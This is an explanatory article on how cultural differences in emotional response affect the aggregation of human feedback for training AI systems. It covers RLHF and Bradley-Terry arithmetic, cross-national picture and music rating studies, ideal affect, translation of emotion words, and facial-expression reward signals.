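# Cross-cultural differences in emotional response and the aggregation of human feedback for AI

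## How human reactions become an AI system's learned values

Cross-cultural differences in emotional response are differences between populations in what people feel, show or want to feel in response to the same thing, such as a compliment or an insult. Psychologists and anthropologists have documented these differences for decades. They matter to AI developers, who train systems partly on human reactions. A *feedback signal* is any human response used in this training, such as a rating, a choice between two outputs, a facial expression or, in experiments, a measurement of the body or brain. *Raters* supply these responses, and the *target population* is the people whose values developers want the system to reflect. If raters react differently from the target population, the system can end up with values that most of its users do not share.

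### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The standard way of turning human reactions into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers that people wrote. Imitation is limited because nobody can write down the one correct level of warmth for a reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. So developers show a rater two answers to the same question and record which one the rater prefers.

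Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer. The training data then contain the question, both answers and the rater's preference, but not the reason for it. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, or may just have liked the more careful tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

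The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for answers the raters preferred and lowers it for answers they rejected. In the last step, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model takes the raters' place in this step and scores answers that none of them saw.

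Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, object to RLHF as a whole because it merely "outsources" the evaluation of outputs to human raters. But even if the method is sound, it depends heavily on who the raters are.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its hidden assumption

Choices become scores through the Bradley–Terry model. Write $s(x)$ for the score of answer $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

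$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(y))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Inverting the formula shows that if a share $p$ of the choices go to $x$, the best-fitting difference is $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes training as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

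Only the differences between these scores matter, as Liu and colleagues note. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the scores don't show whether either answer was good. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how strongly they feel. If everyone in a group mildly prefers the calm answer, the difference is large.

The formula uses the same score $s(x)for every rater instead of a separate score $s_i(x)$ for each rater $i$. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplied the label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops the assumption and gives each type of person their own reward function. A smaller change keeps the shared scores but multiplies the difference between them by a reliability number $\beta$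 for each rater. A careless rater has a $\beta$ near zero and chooses almost at random. This helps with carelessness but not with disagreement, because no positive $\beta$ turns a preference for $x$ into a preference for $y$. A rater who consistently prefers the opposite of what everyone else does therefore looks the same as an unreliable one.

When raters disagree, pooling their comparisons produces one fitted score that depends on, among other things, how the developers drew the sample, rather than a neutral "human preference", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). No one can reliably work out afterwards how the raters disagreed. A 65% share for one answer could come from a thousand people who each waver, or from 650 who would always pick it and 350 who never would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that choices between two answers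 cannot by themselves identify the hidden types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Developers who want to know whether groups disagree should therefore record who made each choice as they collect the data.

### An excited reply and a calm one

In a hypothetical example, someone tells a chatbot about passing an exam, and the chatbot can give an excited reply or a calm one. The target population is split equally between groups A and B, but most of the raters come from group A.

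| Group | Share of target population | Raters in the sample | Raters who prefer the excited reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 900 | 70% |
| B | 50% | 100 | 20% |

In the pooled sample, 630 raters from A and 20 from B choose the excited reply. That is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%, and the Bradley–Terry difference between excited and calm is

$$\ln(0.65/0.35) = +0.62$$

In the target population the share is $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 45\%$, which gives

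$$\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$$

Most of the target population would prefer the calm reply, but the reward model scores the excited one higher.

A less lopsided sample could also get the sign wrong. If a fraction $a$ of the raters come from group A, the pooled share is $0.20 + 0.50a$, which is above one half whenever more than 60% of the raters are from A. Hiring more raters in the same proportions does not help. With 900,000 from A and 100,000 from B, the share is still 65%, and the larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Even at 1,000 raters, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 65% is roughly ten standard errors above an even split.

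The last step of RLHF can make matters much worse. Liu and colleagues give the solution this step aims for, which multiplies the starting model's odds of one reply over another by $e^{d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the score difference and $\tau$ sets how heavily the training penalises drift from that model. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, then at $\tau = 1$ the trained system gives the excited reply 65% of the time, matching the raters. At $\tau = 0.1$ it gives the excited reply 99.8% of the time, even though most of the target population wanted the calm one. With the correct difference of −0.20, the same setting would have produced the excited reply about 12% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the tendency is the same. When the penalty is weak, the system almost always gives the reply that a moderate majority of raters preferred.

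### What an emotion consists of

The arithmetic does not explain why A and B differ, so we need some psychology. Researchers have no agreed definition of emotion, but they largely agree on its parts. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* adopts a list of five from the psychologists Scherer and Moors. *Appraisal* is the evaluation of how a situation affects one's goals, needs and values. *Action preparation* is a readiness to flee, fight or give in. The *bodily response* includes changes in heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size. *Expression* is what shows in the face, voice and posture. *Feeling* is the subjective experience.

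Each kind of feedback signal captures a different part of a person's reaction. A camera records expression, a heart-rate monitor records one bodily response, and a rating is a person's report of a feeling or a judgment. These parts can also vary separately. In an example from Sennesh and Ramstead, a person may experience a racing heart as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what they believe is happening.

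*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotional state feels, and *arousal* is how activated or calm it feels. Fleeing a predator is unpleasant and high in arousal, while resting contentedly is pleasant and low in arousal. The two replies in the example are probably meant to evoke states of similar valence but very different arousal, so a scale that runs only from "unpleasant" to "pleasant" might not capture the disagreement between A and B at all.

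*Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion*, by Blevins and Tsai, defines *culture* as ideas about fundamental aspects of human experience that have historical roots and that people pass on from one generation to the next. Traditions, products and institutions carry and reinforce those ideas. Social classes and genders can have cultures in this sense, though most of the research compares nations. *Cultural neuroscience* compares brain activity between cultural groups, mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. These methods are useful because people cannot report on processes they are unaware of, and may adjust their answers to look good. But a researcher who sees a brain region become active still has to infer what the person was feeling or thinking,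 and can be wrong.

### Independent and interdependent selves

Much of the modern research on culture and emotion goes back to Markus and Kitayama (1991). *Culture and the Self* distinguished two models of what a person is. In the *independent* model, associated with the United States and much of Western Europe, a person is a separate individual whose own traits, feelings and preferences explain their actions. In the *interdependent* model, associated with Japan and other Asian cultures and with African, Latin American and many southern European ones, relationships and roles come first, and a mature person restrains private wishes to fit in with others.

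They illustrate the difference with an American host who asks a friend, "What do you want in your sandwich?" The friend says turkey. A Japanese visitor might be puzzled by the question and answer "I don't know", because in the interdependent model a good host works out what the guest would like and a good guest accepts it gracefully. The example is an illustration, not data, but it suggests a problem for RLHF. Asking a rater to pick the better of two replies is much like asking the American host's question, because it presupposes that people have a preference ready and think it proper to state it.

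Based on the two models, Markus and Kitayama expected anger, frustration and pride, which concern a person's own goals and abilities, to be more common where the independent model prevails. They expected sympathy, shame and feelings of closeness, which concern other people, to be more common where the interdependent model prevails. Later brain studies gave the underlying distinction some support. Blevins and Tsai describe a 2007 experiment in which Chinese participants in China and Westerners from four English-speaking countries judged whether adjectives such as "diligent" described themselves, their mothers or a more distant person. Among Westerners, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that becomes active when people think about themselves, responded more to judgments about the self than to judgments about the mother. Among the Chinese participants, there was no difference. But Chinese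 immigrants who had just arrived in the United States responded more like the Westerners, which is a reason for caution about sorting raters by nationality.

Markus and Kitayama presented their contrast between independent and interdependent selves as a general tendency, and suspected that their "American" self fitted White middle-class men best. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, surveyed 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and needed seven dimensions to describe how people saw themselves. Groups were independent in some ways and interdependent in others. Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, still defend the distinction, but they report that most cultures outside the West and East Asia fall somewhere between the two prototypes. They also argue that the same behaviour can serve either independence or interdependence.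 Open emotional expression, for example, may assert one's individuality in the United States and strengthen ties to others in Latin America. A developer who recruits Japanese raters to represent "non-Western" users therefore learns little about users in Mexico or India.

### Whom the psychology describes

The psychological evidence also has a sampling problem, because most of it comes from people in societies that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, call Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In one leading social psychology journal, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

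Henrich and colleagues allow researchers to generalise tentatively from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that populations hardly vary on the trait being studied, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range. Their review of perception, fairness, reasoning and other subjects found that WEIRD participants were often at the extreme. The review does not settle whether this is true of emotional expression, which they deliberately left out because researchers already expect it to vary. But the same test suits a pool of raters quite well. The sample in the invented example meets neither condition, because the groups differ by 50 percentage points and 90% of the raters come from one of them. How narrow real rater pools are would have to be measured separately.

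### Three causes of a gap between groups

If a developer finds that 70% of one group and 20% of another choose the excited reply, at least three things could explain the difference.

People in the two groups may *feel* differently, with the excited reply delighting most of group A and grating on most of group B. Some real differences in feeling seem to appear very early. Markus and Kitayama describe a study of 11-month-old infants who heard their mothers speak in a joyful, fearful or angry voice while looking at an interesting toy. After an angry voice, American infants took 18 seconds to start moving towards the toy again and Japanese infants took 48. The groups did not differ after a joyful or fearful voice. Infants do not fill in rating scales, so habits of answering cannot explain the result. The suggested explanation, that Japanese infants hear anger less often, is a guess.

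People may also feel the same but *show or report* it differently. A *display rule* is a social norm about how strongly, and to whom, one may show a feeling. A *response style* is a habit of using rating scales in a certain way, such as avoiding the ends, whatever the question. People can also disagree about what a question is for. The psychologist Alfred Bloom gave Americans and Chinese speakers a paragraph stating that punishment and reward both teach children to respect morality, and asked what the two methods had in common. Among the Americans, 97% gave the answer that followed from the text, compared with 65% of the respondents in Hong Kong and 55% of those in Taiwan. Interviews showed that most of the others had understood the paragraph but thought the questioner wanted their considered opinion. Critics attribute some of Bloom's related findings to poor translation. Markus and Kitayama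 think that people with an interdependent self pay more attention to what the person asking expects of them. A rater reading an annotation guideline also has to judge what the person asking expects.

Finally, people may want different feelings. *Ideal affect* is the set of feelings a person would like to have. In *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 124 data sets with more than 31,000 participants and confirmed that ideal affect is distinct from the feelings people actually have. Cultural differences were larger in the feelings people wanted than in the feelings they had. Someone in group B might feel happier after reading the excited reply and still prefer a chatbot that leaves them calm.

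The three causes need different corrections, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm. If group B dislikes the excited reply, its 20% is accurate and the error comes from the mix of raters. Recruiting more people from B, or giving B's choices more weight, brings the overall share to the correct 45%. But B's raters may enjoy the excited reply as often as A's do and choose the calm one because picking effusive praise seems immodest. If the developer wants to know which reply people enjoy, the correct share is then 70% in both groups. The lopsided sample's 65% was nearly right, and giving B more weight would lower it to 45%, wrongly making the calm reply appear more popular. The developer needs a better measurement instead, such as a more private way of answering or a question that sounds less like a test of manners. If B's raters enjoy the excited reply but want to feel calm, their choices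 are accurate and counting smiles on camera would be misleading. The developer then has to ask people what they want to feel, and decide what to do when the groups want different things.

A developer cannot tell from choices alone which of these situations they are in, because all of them produce the same 70% and 20%. Sennesh and Ramstead argue more generally that behaviour depends on beliefs and values together, so nobody can infer the values from behaviour without knowing the beliefs. The psychological literature often leaves the question open too. Markus and Kitayama, for example, predicted that people with independent selves would express emotions like anger more often "and perhaps" experience them more often, which covers two of the three causes. Brain scans may not settle the question either. Blevins and Tsai list as an unsolved problem what to conclude when two groups differ in their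 reports and behaviour but not in their neural responses, and they doubt that such a difference can be dismissed as mere self-presentation. A developer can at least also ask some raters in each group how each reply made them feel and, separately, how they would have liked to feel.

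## What people from different populations report feeling

A developer who wants to know how a reply made raters feel can ask them. Psychologists have done this for decades with pictures, films and music, and have sometimes used the same material with people in several countries. Their results roughly indicate which answers a developer can compare across populations and which depend on the wording of the question.

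### The same pictures in different countries

The best-known set of test pictures is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), which has more than 800 photographs ranging from landscapes to mutilated bodies. People usually rate them with the Self-Assessment Manikin, which uses cartoon figures that need no translation. It has a row of five figures for valence, from smiling to frowning, and another for arousal, from wide-eyed to sleepy. People mark a figure or the gap between two, which gives a score from 1 to 9.

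Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults*, showed 816 of the pictures to 120 students at Zhejiang University in China and compared their ratings with those that 100 students in Florida had given in 2001. Chinese and American women differed significantly in their valence ratings on 32% of the pictures, and men on 20%. In their arousal ratings, women differed significantly on 12% and men on 16%. The Chinese students gave the lower rating in most of the valence differences.

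Huang and colleagues set a very strict threshold because they ran so many tests. With 50 to 67 people in each group, the groups' ratings of a picture had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to pass it (a standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings within a group). The percentages therefore count only large gaps, and there were probably many smaller ones. Culture may not explain all of the large gaps, though. The two sets of ratings were collected eleven years apart, and the Chinese team excluded smokers, drinkers, left-handers and anyone with a psychiatric history, which they concede may have exaggerated the cultural difference.

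The clearest disagreement was over erotic pictures, and it appeared only among women. Of 100 such pictures, 69 received an average rating at or above the midpoint from American women, compared with 33 from Chinese women. Among men, the counts were 83 for Americans and 85 for Chinese. Chinese women liked weddings and clothed couples best, while American women gave their highest ratings to pictures with nudity. A developer who compared the two countries without separating men from women would have seen a smaller difference and missed that it came from women.

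A smaller study found hardly any difference between its groups. In *Nencki Affective Picture System* (2017), Riegel, Moslehi and colleagues had 40 students in Tehran and 39 European students in Warsaw, mostly Poles, rate 170 pictures from a newer set. Average valence was 4.71 among the Iranians and 4.87 among the Europeans, and average arousal was 3.41 and 3.40, respectively. The content of a picture, such as whether it showed a face or a landscape, affected the ratings far more than the viewer's group did.

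The study does not establish that Iranians and Europeans feel the same. The valence gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, and a study with 79 participants would miss a real gap of that size more than half the time. The Nencki set also excluded famous places and culture-specific objects, which removed some of the most likely sources of disagreement. The sessions ran in English, which limited the Iranian sample to students who spoke it well, and Riegel and colleagues suspect that Western influence made these students less different from the Europeans.

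In earlier IAPS studies that Riegel and colleagues review, Italians, Bosnians, Chileans and Brazilians reported more arousal than Americans, Swedes reported less, and Germans and Hungarians reported about the same, so the differences do not divide simply between East and West.

### Different averages, similar order

Two populations can give different average ratings and still rank things in the same order. In *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population*, Gomes, Benrós and Semin (2023) asked 101 Portuguese adults to rate 200 images, mostly of animals, that a Japanese sample had already rated. The Japanese valence ratings averaged 0.8 points lower on the nine-point scale. But both samples rated the disgusting images most unpleasant, then the frightening ones, then the rest, and the gap between the samples was about the same for all three kinds.

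Arousal was more complicated:

| Images | Average arousal, Japan | Average arousal, Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 6.15 | 5.08 |
| Disgusting | 5.65 | 4.55 |
| Neither | 3.70 | 4.00 |

The order is again the same, but the distance from top to bottom is more than twice as large in Japan.

A simple model covers both patterns. Suppose that $u(x)$ is how pleasant or arousing people find item $x$, and that group $g$ reports it as

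$$r_g(x) = a_g + b_g\,u(x), \qquad b_g > 0$$

Here $a_g$ shifts all of the group's ratings up or down, and $b_g$ stretches or compresses them. If Japanese raters score one batch of replies and Portuguese raters score another, the shift alone could make the first batch look 0.8 points worse. In a choice between two replies, $a_g$ cancels out, and a positive $b_g$ cannot reverse the order. This is a good reason to collect choices, or at least to have every group rate the same items. (Statistical corrections for such habits of answering are a separate matter.)

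The protection works only if the groups share the same $u$, and music ratings give some idea of how far they do. *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (2026) compared countries' average ratings of the same popular songs. The median correlation between two countries was 0.93 for arousal and 0.70 for valence, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. These figures overstate the agreement because the researchers first filled in missing ratings statistically. For unfamiliar vocal music, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.94 with missing ratings filled in, but the median without that step was 0.62, or 0.77 after a correction for noise.

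Even a high correlation leaves room for many opposite choices. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two groups whose averages correlate at $r$ will put a random pair of items in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.93, two groups order about 12% of pairs differently, and at 0.70, about 25%. Some of those reversals would be noise, but two replies to the same message are usually much more alike than two random songs, and close pairs are the easiest to reverse. So a correlation across a wide range of material doesn't prove that groups will agree about the pairs that raters see.

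Differences between populations can be sharper when people are asked to name an emotion. Raters in Japan and Portugal also classed each animal image as disgusting, frightening or neither, and 24 of the 200 images (12%) fell into different groups in the two countries. Thirteen were disgusting to the Japanese sample and frightening to the Portuguese one. In a second study, Gomes and colleagues gave Portuguese students more options, including happiness, and a fourth group of images appeared. Some images that had looked neutral were in fact pleasant, but the first questionnaire had no option for pleasant emotions.

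*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) gives an even starker example from art, a landscape with a ruined city for which 80% of Arabic-language annotators chose "awe" and all the Chinese-language annotators chose "contentment". This is only one painting, picked as a case study. Both words are positive, so a scale from unpleasant to pleasant might not have shown the split at all. The annotators in this data set also wrote a short explanation in their own language, which helps to show whether they saw the same thing in the picture. *ArtECulture* (2026) builds a test for AI models from the same data, but keeps an image only if a majority within each language community agreed on an emotion. This gives clean labels but discards images that divided people within a community.

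### Why researchers rebuild film sets

Film clips produce stronger emotions than photographs, and they contain more culture-specific content. Deng, Yang and Zhou (2017), in *A New Standardized Emotional Film Database for Asian Culture*, built a new set of clips partly because some in a widely used American collection had failed to produce the intended emotions in Asian viewers. They give the example of a host who tells a guest to help themselves from the refrigerator. An American guest may enjoy the freedom to choose, while a Chinese guest may feel neglected, because taking food from someone else's refrigerator is considered rude in China. If the two watched a film of that scene, they would see the same events but react to different meanings.

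Their set has 64 clips with Asian actors, covering seven emotions and a neutral state. They intended it for Chinese, Japanese and Korean viewers but tested it only on 110 Chinese students. One clip meant to cause anger is described as "Japanese bully Chinese people". It angered the Chinese students but is unlikely to affect Japanese viewers the same way. A set made for "Asia", like one made for "the West", may therefore not produce the same emotions in every country it is meant for.

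Yousefi and Amani Rad (2026), in *Building bridges to emotion*, used mostly foreign films with Persian subtitles, screened the words and images for cultural and religious fit, and tested 27 clips on 300 Iranian viewers. Many of the older clips for sadness, fear and disgust passed the screening. The team judged that none of the happiness clips from earlier studies would work in Iran, and chose four new ones, including Mr. Bean trying to cheat in an exam. They did not test the rejected clips, so nobody knows how badly those would have done.

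Emotional responses to pleasant material may transfer less well between populations than responses to unpleasant material. The results for erotic pictures suggest this, as does the Nencki study, where valence and arousal for pictures that people liked were much more strongly correlated among Europeans (0.74) than among Iranians (0.43). The animal images are a partial counterexample, because their largest gaps in arousal were for fear and disgust. Still, chatbot developers mostly ask about pleasant things, such as which of two friendly replies is better, and they should not assume that agreement about snakes and corpses extends to these questions.

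### What people want to feel

All of these studies asked what people felt. Affect valuation theory, which the psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues introduced in 2006, also covers the feelings people want to have, called ideal affect. According to the theory, culture shapes ideal affect more than it shapes actual affect, the feelings people do have, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect. The theory also holds that people act partly to reach the feelings they want. *Ideal Affect*, an early statement of the theory, concentrates on American and East Asian cultures and on pleasant states that are either high-arousal, such as excitement, or low-arousal, such as calm.

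Tsai's team used the independent and interdependent models of the self to predict that Americans would value excitement more and East Asians would value calm more. The team reasoned that excitement helps people change their surroundings to suit themselves, while calm helps them notice their surroundings and adjust to them. To test this, researchers ask people how much of the time they feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, and then how much of the time they would ideally like to, using the same five-point scale for both questions. In the second of the two original studies, European Americans valued excitement more, and calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese did.

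The 2025 meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues shows how those findings have held up. Its cultural comparisons cover about 10,500 European Americans, 1,900 East Asian Americans and 8,300 East Asians, in data from 2002 to 2022. (Only 5 of the 16 scales passed the test for comparing raw averages, so the comparisons use scores adjusted for each person's way of using the scale. The raw scores gave a similar pattern.)

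European Americans valued excitement more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations, and this gap showed no sign of changing over the years. The groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement they actually felt. Across excitement and calm together, the differences averaged 0.18 standard deviations for the feelings people valued (ideal affect) and 0.06 for the feelings they had (actual affect), as the theory predicts.

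The earlier gap in how much European Americans and East Asians valued calm disappeared in studies by Tsai's own team and reversed in studies by other teams, where European Americans valued calm more. European Americans also valued calm more in the combined data, by 0.15 standard deviations.

These are small differences between broad groups. A gap of 0.32 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen European American will value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time. The gap between two East Asian groups was much larger. South Koreans valued excitement more than Japanese by 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen South Korean will value it more than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 73% of the time. People forty years older valued excitement less by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly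 the size of the gap between European Americans and East Asians. A developer who writes "East Asian users prefer calm" into a specification would be wrong about many of those users, and would miss that European Americans also reported valuing calm more than excitement.

People's stated preferences may not predict their choices. Tsai and colleagues describe economic games in which players decided how much money to entrust to people who looked excited, calm or neutral. East Asians gave more to calm-looking people. European Americans gave equally to calm-looking and excited-looking people, although they had said they valued calm more.

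### Why group profiles expire

The calm gap most likely changed because European Americans' ideal level of calm rose by about 0.009 points a year, or nearly 0.2 points over two decades, while the other groups showed no significant trend. The evidence is fairly weak, because the rise was only just significant and the test of whether the trend differed between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Tsai and colleagues speculate that terrorism, financial crises, political polarisation and social media made Americans want more calm, or that meditation became more familiar. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the 2006 result today would be correcting for a difference that has disappeared or changed direction.

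Group profiles like these should include the date they were measured and the population they came from, and developers should measure them again before relying on them. Otherwise, developers can easily mistake a change over time for a difference between cultures. The comparison of Chinese ratings from 2012 with American ratings from 2001 is open to this mistake.

### Emotion words in translation

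Most questionnaires need words, and emotion words do not match exactly across languages. Researchers can compare vocabularies on a large scale by studying *colexification*, where a language has a single word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which covers both "humorous" and "odd", and Russian "ruka", which covers both "arm" and "hand". This often happens when speakers see two concepts as similar, so researchers can count how often languages use one word for, say, anger and envy, and map which emotions are closely related in each language family.

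According to *Beyond English*, English "anger" is mostly associated with wrath and rage, while the corresponding concept is closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and closer to pride in Austronesian languages such as Malay and Tagalog. The evidence comes from dictionaries, so it does not prove that people in the Caucasus experience anger differently, but it suggests that a translated question about anger may bring other things to mind.

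*Two Sides of Emotion* reports that Koreans, Chinese and Canadians all rated surprise as significantly more negative than Americans did (2.43, 2.38 and 2.21, against 1.82). If a developer asks which reply is "more surprising" and treats the answer as praise, the same answer will mean something slightly different from a Korean rater than from an American one.

Some concepts have no good English equivalent. *The relational ground of emotion* discusses *umbilini*, an isiXhosa word for an intuitive unease that people feel in their internal organs and treat as a source of knowledge. Translators might choose "anxiety", but standard anxiety scales don't measure its bodily and spiritual aspects. *Nagaa*, in the language of the Borana Oromo of East Africa, is a peace that depends on harmony between God, people and nature, so "contentment" is an incomplete translation.

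*GlobalMood* (2025) collected almost a million ratings of songs in five languages and found that many translated mood words applied to much the same songs, though agreement varied even among six common words such as "happy", "sad", "love" and "calm". *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people from different cultures largely agreed about "sad" and "cheerful" but less about "dreamy" and "love". It proposes collecting emotion terms from people in each culture, rather than translating a list from English, and having a separate group check that the terms describe emotions. This takes longer than asking a language model for a translation, but *GlobalMood* warns that such translations may lose shades of meaning. An easier safeguard is to ask people whether they understand the words. Tsai's team sometimes dropped "euphoria" because too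 many participants didn't understand it.

### Which questions travel best

None of these studies compared question formats across countries, so any ranking of formats is partly inference. The safest format is probably to have raters in every group choose between the same two replies, because this removes differences in how people use a scale. The question should also specify who is receiving the reply. Blevins and Tsai report that European Americans tend to feel more intense emotion when they think about themselves, and East Asian Americans when they think about their families. The gap between groups may therefore differ depending on whether raters are asked "Which reply would you rather get?" or "Which would you rather your sister got?"

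Simple ratings of valence and arousal come next, preferably collected with pictures such as the manikin figures. Developers need both ratings because neither is clearly more universal. Countries agreed more about arousal in music, but valence showed the more consistent pattern in the animal images. These ratings are more useful for comparing items within a group than for comparing averages between groups.

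Measuring ideal affect requires a separate question. "Which reply makes you happier?" does not measure it well, because it assumes that happier is better. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* finds that people do not universally want to maximise happiness, and that the level they consider ideal differs between societies. A developer comparing the excited and calm replies to someone who has passed an exam could ask "How would you like to feel after telling someone this news?" before showing either reply, so that the replies do not influence the answer.

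Questions that depend on a single emotion word work least well across cultures, especially if the word is subtle and the list of answers is short. If a developer needs such questions, the answers should include positive options and "other", and some raters in each group should explain their choices in their own language.

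## Facial expressions as a feedback signal

Ratings depend on translated words and on how people use a scale, whereas a camera can record facial expressions without either, and without effort from the rater. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a signal that people give off without trying could be useful. Its usefulness depends on how well facial expressions reveal feelings, and on whether the same expression reveals the same feeling in every population.

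### From a smile to a reward

Systems usually turn video of a person's face into a feedback signal in three steps. Software measures facial movements, such as raised lip corners or a furrowed brow. A model then turns those movements into a guess about the person's feelings, such as a score for amusement. Finally, a formula converts the guess into a number that training uses as a reward, much as RLHF uses a reward model's score. Some systems skip the middle step. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) maps facial features to reward without naming an emotion.

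In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve a model that draws cats, crabs and other simple subjects. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded them. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The team then recorded the reactions of 28 viewers to 334 sketches. Because resting faces differ, they measured each expression against that viewer's own average. One network learned to predict the reactions from the numerical code behind each sketch, and another learned to alter the code to improve the predicted reaction.

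In a blind test, new viewers chose a sketch from the tuned model 2,843 times and one from the original model 1,770 times (62% to 38%), so the method worked with very little data. But seven people had decided which expressions counted as approval, and the paper does not report where they came from. If people in another population frown with concentration at drawings they find interesting, the same rule would count against drawings they like. Viewers also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble.

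Other early systems relied on similarly narrow or artificial reactions. *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) trained the reward for a simulated car on the smiles of five people, four of them men. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied 498 people who trained a game-playing agent by pressing keys, and predicted the key presses from their faces. Participants who knew that their faces would train the agent exaggerated their expressions, which made their feedback easier to predict. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) notes that the software may take a moment to turn an expression into feedback, and by then the agent may be doing something else.

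More recent designs apply the idea to language models. Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues, in *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation*, propose an assistant that learns whether to speak to someone in a neutral or an enthusiastic style. The face is one of several possible inputs. If the software detects emotion $e_i$ at moment $i$, and $V(e_i)$ is the valence of that emotion, the reward for turn $t$ of the conversation is the average

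$$R_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} V(e_i)$$

The assistant counts a style as a success if $R_t$ is at least as high as it was on the previous turn. If someone's face hardly moves, the software may label it "neutral" on every turn. The reward would then never change, every style would count as a success, and the assistant would learn nothing about which style that person prefers. Tamantini and colleagues have so far tested only whether GPT-4 writes the two styles differently, using ten example remarks. They have not yet tested whether the assistant learns from real faces.

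The closest thing to a working signal for chatbots uses gaze and mouse movements instead of facial expressions. Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 paid online workers looked and how they moved the mouse while reading answers. Adding these data raised the accuracy of predicting workers' preferred answers from 55% to 64%, with mouse movements contributing more than gaze. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions too. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice assistant that improves itself from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". *Affective-CARA* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning systems of this kind typically have no explicit way to reward cultural fit.

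### The dispute over universal expressions

All of these systems assume that a smile or a frown means roughly the same thing on everyone's face. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026) write in *From seeing to showing* that whether faces reliably mirror feelings is still highly contested.

The classic evidence for universality is a 1971 study of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. They chose people who had had little contact with outsiders, told each adult a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked which of three photographed faces fitted it. Large majorities picked the expected face for most emotions, although they often failed to tell fear from surprise. In other studies, Ekman and his colleagues showed people a face and asked them to choose a word for it from a short list.

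Both designs use *forced choice*, which can produce agreement where little exists. Suppose the story is about a man who is about to fight, and the three photographs show a smile, a drooping sad face and a scowl. A viewer who knows only that fights are unpleasant can rule out the smile. If the sad face also looks too tired for a fight, the scowl is the only one left, and the viewer will pick it without ever having linked scowls to anger. More generally, if a share $k$ of viewers truly make the link and the others guess among $m$ options they cannot rule out, the expected agreement is

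$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With $k = 30\%$ and two options left, agreement is 65%, although fewer than a third of viewers would have called the face angry in their own words. The psychologist James Russell showed in the 1990s that viewers may even agree on a different word if the list leaves out the expected one.

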